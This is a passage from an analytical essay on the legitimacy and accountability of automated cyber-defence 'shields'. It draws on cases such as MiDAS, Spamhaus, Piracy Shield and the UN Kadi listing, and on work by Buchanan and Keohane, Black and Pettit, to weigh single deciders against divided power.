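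MiDAS also suggests that notice matters a great deal. Its victims had 30 days to appeal, but for many this right was useless because the deadline had passed before they knew there was anything to appeal.

e360's case shows the limit of notice. The company knew that Spamhaus had listed it and complained, but Spamhaus disagreed and was the only one that could remove the listing. Someone in that position needs a decision from a person who didn't make the original one. Spamhaus may have been right about e360, of course, and an appeal that every spammer could use to delay a listing would make the list useless. A shield can avoid that problem by acting first and offering a quick independent review afterwards.

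All four systems had an identifiable body that could reverse the act, so they can't show what happens when no such body exists. The closest example is Piracy Shield in early 2024, before the law provided a way to unblock anything. Even then, AGCOM could presumably have removed an entry in practice, but it had no duty to answer a site owner who asked.

Involving many parties slowed recovery and payment. CrowdStrike could withdraw its file centrally, but technicians in thousands of organisations had to repair the computers. e360 couldn't prove its losses, partly because so many providers had made separate decisions about its mail. So the hospital might get its account back quickly from a shield with five services and still spend years establishing who owes it money.

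Mistakes also seem to be corrected sooner when they affect many people at once. The quickest corrections followed mistakes that hit millions of people at the same moment. MiDAS made its mistakes one household at a time, so each household could think it was the only one. If a shared feed locked out 3,000 accounts in a night, the agency's director would probably be dealing with it within the hour, but ten unrelated lockouts a day might go on for years.

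If a block expires automatically, a mistaken one ends even if no one notices it. Sommese and colleagues observe that France always blocked pirate streams for a set period, after a regulator had verified the report, and they think the time limit is probably why France has had few complaints about damage to other sites. France has since passed a bill allowing immediate blocking. Automatic expiry carries little risk when the target is a pirate stream of a football match, which ends after ninety minutes, but it is riskier when an attacker could wait for the block to lapse.

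### What would make better evidence

These four cases are well known because something went badly wrong. When a bank freezes a card by mistake and unfreezes it after a two-minute phone call, no court writes an opinion about it. So the cases can show how correction fails, but not how often. They also differ in many ways, including the country, the type of harm, the wealth of the victims and whether a government was involved, and with only four cases, almost any explanation will fit.

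They also resemble the hospital's shield only in part. People at rights holders choose the targets for Piracy Shield, and people at Spamhaus maintain its lists. MiDAS applied fixed rules, and CrowdStrike's failure was a programming error, not a mistaken judgement about a threat. The lessons about notice probably still apply to the shield, because someone whose account has stopped working needs the same information whatever kind of software stopped it.

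The number of complaints doesn't show how many blocks were mistakes. Of the 10,918 internet addresses on the leaked Italian list, 152, or 1.4 percent, had been unblocked. That could mean that Piracy Shield made few mistakes or that hardly anyone managed to complain. AGCOM could estimate the error rate by drawing 400 blocked addresses at random and checking what each one hosts. If 20 of them were harmless, the error rate would be about 5 percent, give or take two points, and roughly 540 of the addresses still blocked would be mistakes.

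To learn what speeds up correction, researchers would need a record of every wrongful act that such a check found, including those nobody had complained about. For each act, the operator would note how many organisations took part, when the shield acted, when the victim found out, when the victim reached someone with the power to reverse it, when that person decided and when the victim was working normally again. An agency could then introduce better notices in one region before the others and see whether delays there got shorter. Testing the effect of the number of organisations would be harder, because it would require two shields that do the same job under the same rules, one run by a single organisation and the other by several.

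## Whether a shield without a single decider can be legitimate

Even if the agency restored every wrongly suspended account within an hour, the hospital could still ask what right the agency had to run such a shield over other people's accounts. A statute would settle the legal question, but a parliament can give an agency powers that no agency should have.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish an institution's right to rule from the widespread belief that it has that right. A shield that hid its mistakes well might be popular without having the right, and a shield that had the right might be hated for publishing every mistake. An opinion poll can measure only the belief. The belief still matters in practice, because hospitals and cloud providers that distrust a shield will look for ways around it.

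### A standard for institutions that nobody elects

Buchanan and Keohane were writing about bodies like the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council, which affect people in many countries without a world electorate to vote for them. They don't think the consent of states is enough, because many states are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens. They also think it unrealistic to demand global democracy, or to demand that an institution be fully just before anyone supports it. Their standard requires the continuing consent of democratic states and three other things:

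- *Minimal moral acceptability*: the institution does not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of the least controversial human rights.
- *Comparative benefit*: it provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better without excessive costs of switching.
- *Institutional integrity*: there is no pattern of glaring differences between what it does and the goals and procedures it professes.

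An institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of these conditions it meets. It may sometimes be legitimate without meeting them all if the alternatives are bad enough.

Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets the conditions, because insiders know more about it. Buchanan and Keohane therefore also require openness. The institution must justify its more controversial policies in public and give outsiders information they can use. They compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car. Outsiders must also be able to challenge who holds the institution to account and by what standards. Buchanan and Keohane say the World Bank has traditionally been very accountable to its biggest donors, but that this doesn't ensure a hearing for the people its rules affect.

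This standard doesn't require a single decider. The hospital's shield does poorly on it for other reasons. One lockout isn't a persistent injustice, but the comparative benefit is doubtful, because a shield that blocked only the suspicious address would have given the same protection with much less disruption. The agency also claimed to act on probabilities above 0.85, but for any account flagged through the shared feed it was acting on 0.23. If that happened night after night, it would be a failure of integrity, even though nobody was lying.

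Openness is harder to apply here. Buchanan and Keohane worry about insiders who keep what they know from outsiders, but the agency's own staff didn't know about the shared feed. An operator that divides its shield among suppliers needs a duty to find things out as well as to disclose them.

### Several bodies and several audiences

Black's *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (2008) examines when people accept a regulator in practice, particularly where several bodies regulate together and some have no legal mandate. She finds that different audiences apply different tests. Some care about law and fair procedure, and others about whether the regulator's aims are just, or whether it is effective or democratic. In the hospital's case, the cloud providers might care mostly about stopping attacks, while the hospital's lawyer would care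 about procedure.

A regulator can lose one group's support by satisfying another. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, wanted the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help enforce them. Both found its blacklists of uncooperative countries unacceptable, so it had to abandon them. A shield that depends on many partners may also have to give up methods its partners reject, which could make it milder or just less effective.

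Black also describes three ways to hold several bodies to account. One body can answer for all, each can answer for the whole, or each can answer only for its own part. The last would leave the hospital without an answer about the shared feed. If each answered for the whole, supplier D would have to explain a purchase it knew nothing about. It seems best for the agency to answer for everything, provided it can compel the suppliers to give it information.

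### The case for an identifiable decider

Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" and thought it could be worse than ordinary tyranny, because no one is left to answer for what is done. *Rule by Algorithm*, by Irimia and Foster, connects her phrase with a long line of horror stories about offices and files.

Her worry can be made into a three-part argument. First, people subject to power are owed reasons, and a reason is something somebody weighed. "Two flags appeared and the score passed 0.85" explains why the hospital lost its account but doesn't justify the loss, because nobody had compared the hospital's interests with anyone else's. Second, people must be able to remove whoever uses the power badly, but voters can't remove a threshold. Third, people must be able to withdraw their consent. A customer who dislikes a bank's fraud checks can change banks, but the agency's shield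 covers every cloud provider in the country, so the hospital can only withdraw its support from whoever is in charge.

Older writers went further and wanted every state to have one supreme authority. Pettit (2024), in *Dispersing Power within the State*, traces this view to Jean Bodin, who published his theory of sovereignty four years after the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of French Protestants. Bodin argued that laws are commands, that commands need a commander, and that several commanders might contradict one another. Thomas Hobbes agreed and warned that divided powers destroy each other.

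The modern argument often focuses on opacity. John Danaher, for example, has argued that rule by algorithm threatens legitimacy because people can't understand its decisions. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity makes rule illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. This seems right, since hardly anyone thinks an email provider wrongs its customers because they can't follow how its spam filter works. The hospital has a complaint because it couldn't contest the suspension before its patients were at risk. Answering that complaint requires someone who must listen and can act, but not someone who decides every case.

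### The case for dividing power

Pettit defends the opposite tradition, which he traces to the Roman republic. There, two consuls shared the highest office and citizens could appeal to tribunes against officials. In his wider work he argues that people are unfree if someone else *could* interfere with them at will, even if that person is kind and never does. On this view, a single official who could disable any account would dominate everyone with an account, including people whose accounts the official never touched.

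A bad national government usually has rivals abroad, and its victims can sometimes leave. Victims of a bad decider over a worldwide shield might have nowhere to go, and anyone who captured the decider's office would also control the shield. This is a strong argument against having a single decider. The Foresight Institute's fear of a single point of failure is much the same.

Pettit answers Bodin with a story from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A visitor to Oxford sees all the colleges, then asks where the university is, not realising that the colleges make up the university. Pettit thinks Bodin makes a similar mistake by looking for a sovereign among the parts of the state, because the sovereign can be the state that the parts form together. But Pettit says the parts must work under rules that make the result coherent. The Irish Times' *The State by Philip Pettit* (2023) quotes his view that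 a state also needs "a single voice" that officials can rally behind and that tells citizens where they stand. An extract from the same book in Princeton Alumni Weekly adds that a state must be unified enough to make its laws determinate and decentralised enough to guard against danger.

He also says people can control divided powers by demanding reasons, challenging officials in court or through protest, and electing some officials while an open process appoints others. These controls often work even when no one uses them, because officials are more careful when they know people could object.

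Requiring several bodies to approve a change makes abuse less likely, but it also blocks more good changes. Suppose three independent bodies must all approve any major change to a worldwide shield, such as extending it to a new kind of target, and each would approve 10 percent of abusive changes and block 10 percent of good ones. Together they would approve only one abusive change in 1,000, but they would block 27 percent of good changes (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271). If two approvals out of three were enough, both error rates would be 2.8 percent. The calculation would be worthless if the three bodies answered to the same political leaders, because their decisions would not be independent.

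Pettit accepts that a state can divide power too much. He thinks American government suffers from gridlock partly because voters elect the president and Congress separately, and he prefers Australia's more moderate division. He calls parts of this comparison tentative, and comparing two countries that differ in so many ways can't establish much.

### Both arguments applied to the hospital

If a duty officer approved every suspension, the hospital could identify who decided. But an officer who saw only the score of 0.90 would have little control over the decision and could give no reason for it beyond the score. Getting that officer removed would not help the hospital, because the next one would see the same score.

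The argument for divided power doesn't make this shield legitimate either. The agency divided the work among five services but kept nearly all the power. The Roman tribunes could block an official's act, but none of the five services could block a mistake, and no supplier was responsible for objecting to one. The agency alone chose the threshold and could change it. Anyone who captured the agency would have controlled the whole shield, despite its four suppliers.

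An operator can run many services under one all-powerful office, or a single piece of software overseen by a parliament, a court and an independent inspector. The second arrangement protects much better against domination, although an engineer would call it more centralised.

### Whether a body above the shield is enough

If nobody can decide each case in time, an independent board could still answer for the shield. It could defend the threshold in public, hear complaints, reverse suspensions and dismiss the director, and parliament could dismiss the board. This would meet most of the demands that someone give reasons for the shield's actions and be removable from office. The board would need the suppliers' records, the power to pause the shield, and protection from dismissal by the agency.

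The board couldn't weigh the hospital's situation before the account was suspended. This may be tolerable when a suspension lasts an hour and harms nobody, but giving reasons after a death doesn't help the person who died. A board that oversees the shield can therefore replace a decider within it for small, reversible acts. It is a poor substitute when the act is lethal, except perhaps where the targets are as alike as incoming missiles and one decision made in advance can fit them all.

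The United Nations has tried something similar with the blacklists of the Security Council's sanctions committee, which Buchanan and Keohane mention as an example of global rules that can harm individuals. In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda, and governments froze his assets. The Council's fifteen members sat on the committee and decided by consensus, so any one of them could keep a name on the list. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU measure against him because he had no proper chance to answer the case against him or to have a court review it.

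The Council created an ombudsperson in 2009 to examine such complaints. In 2011 it reversed the default, so a name that the ombudsperson recommends removing now comes off after 60 days unless all the members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. Kadi came off the list in October 2012.

Power over the list was divided throughout, but at first the division helped keep people on the list rather than protect them. The Council improved the process without appointing a single decider, by assigning someone to hear complaints and making inaction favour the complainant. Still, Kadi waited eleven years, and the change came only after a court outside the UN had objected.

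Buchanan and Keohane later proposed a larger body for armed drones, outlined in Just Security's *It's Time for an International Drone Accountability Regime*. An assembly of states would work alongside a council of non-state groups, and an ombudsperson would investigate strikes. States would have to publish their reasons for each strike within two weeks. In *Toward a Drone Accountability Regime*, a reply to their critics, they concede that there is no guarantee the plan is politically feasible. States have not adopted it.

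Two weeks would be too slow to help a locked-out hospital, but the rule would force an operator to have reasons it was willing to publish. An agency that suspends 2,000 accounts a year would have to explain five or six suspensions a day, which a small staff could manage. A shield that blocked thousands of addresses a day would have to explain most blocks by category and give individual reasons only to those who complained.

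### People outside the operator's territory

Suppose attackers send their traffic through a clinic's server in a neighbouring country, and the shield disables the server. The clinic has no vote or representative in the operator's country. If the shield prevents €10 million of losses at home and causes €1 million abroad, its net benefit is €9 million, but the people abroad have only lost. Buchanan and Keohane recognise that people will disagree about whether an institution is fair when some members benefit much more than others, and the clinic is not a member.

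The philosopher Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that a state that uses force to control its borders must justify this to foreigners as well as citizens, because it coerces both. David Miller replied in 2010 that keeping people out isn't coercion, because it only prevents them from doing one particular thing. A shield that blocks the clinic's traffic at the operator's own border likewise leaves the clinic with everything it had. But if the operator disables the server, it takes something away from the clinic, so even someone who agrees with Miller should probably accept that the operator owes the clinic a justification.

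Giving a vote to everyone a shield might hit would be hard, since that could mean nearly everyone with an internet connection. A more practical minimum would give foreigners the same right as citizens to complain to a board that includes some members the operator didn't choose.

Operators may not offer this right voluntarily. Black suggests that regulators are more likely to ignore groups they don't depend on, especially if those groups can't pressure them and their demands would restrict the regulators. Her example is the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks and in 2008 still excluded China and India. It admitted both in 2009, after the financial crisis had made their cooperation more valuable. A foreign clinic is unlikely ever to have that leverage, so its own government would have to demand the right on its behalf.

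### What people blame and accept

If a divided shield hits the wrong target, the public might blame everyone, nobody or the most visible person. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a pair of bank workers who had made a harmful lending mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The pair was either two humans or a human and an AI, and nothing in the story showed which of them had caused the mistake. Participants then rated the human's responsibility from 0 to 100.

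The human got more of the blame when the partner was an AI. The last column gives the difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually called a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Experiment | People | Whose responsibility they rated | Extra points with an AI partner | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Their own, as an imagined team member | 7.0 | 0.24 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | Someone else's | 14.2 | 0.71 |
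| 2, minor harm | as above | Someone else's | 11.1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Their own | 10.4 | 0.52 |
| 4, other person | 601 in both versions | Someone else's | 9.0 | 0.40 |
| 4, self | as above | Their own | 10.3 | 0.46 |

People seemed to blame the human more because they thought the AI had less freedom to act differently. Whether they thought the AI had a mind did not explain the result. The effect appeared every time, but Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their plans in advance, and all the stories were about bank loans. They also tested only a human paired with one AI, so the results don't show what happens when five AI services act together.

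The human in these stories worked beside the AI, like a duty officer, but a director who hands the whole job to machines is in a different position. In 2012 the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher reported laboratory games in which people could make an unfair choice themselves or delegate it to someone else. Delegating shifted much of the punishment to the other person. Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl later found in an experiment that people avoided punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person.

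These results suggest that a shield could protect its leaders from blame while increasing the blame on the junior staff who work with it. They don't prove this, because the sums in such games are small and the participants have no newspapers or parliamentary inquiries to tell them who set up the system. A director who had ignored a warning about shared feeds would probably be blamed much more than these results suggest.

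There is less evidence about acceptance. In 2020 Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people in Germany to judge different ways of making European Union policy. They tended to see decisions by an algorithm alone as illegitimate. They rated the process and results of joint decisions by politicians and an algorithm about as highly as those of the existing system, but saw the existing system as more open to citizens. This suggests that people want humans involved, but the experiment didn't vary the number of algorithms. It is still an open question whether splitting a decision among several AI services makes people less willing to accept it.

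### Evidence that would settle the matter

Researchers could cheaply test whether people would accept a shield without a single decider. They could tell everyone the same story about the locked-out hospital, but vary whether one AI system or five made the decision and whether an independent board could reverse it. Participants would say whether they accepted the shield and how much they blamed the duty officer, the director and the suppliers. The researchers would need about 270 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups as small as 0.24 standard deviations. They should also repeat the experiment in a country that the shield could hit but whose citizens couldn't vote on it.

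That would show only what people believe. To judge whether divided shields have the right to act, investigators could send test complaints to many operators and record who gave a relevant reason, who could change the result, and whether foreigners were treated the same as citizens. If shields with a strong board did as well as systems in which an official decides each case, the argument for a decider would be much weaker, at least for reversible acts. If complainants kept getting a score and the name of another office, defenders of divided power would have to explain what the division protects.

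Some of the disagreement would remain even if the records were perfect. A person who believes that everyone is owed a human judgement before losing something important will object to the hospital's lockout, however good the board is. Someone who mainly fears domination will object to a worldwide decider, even one that has been kind so far.
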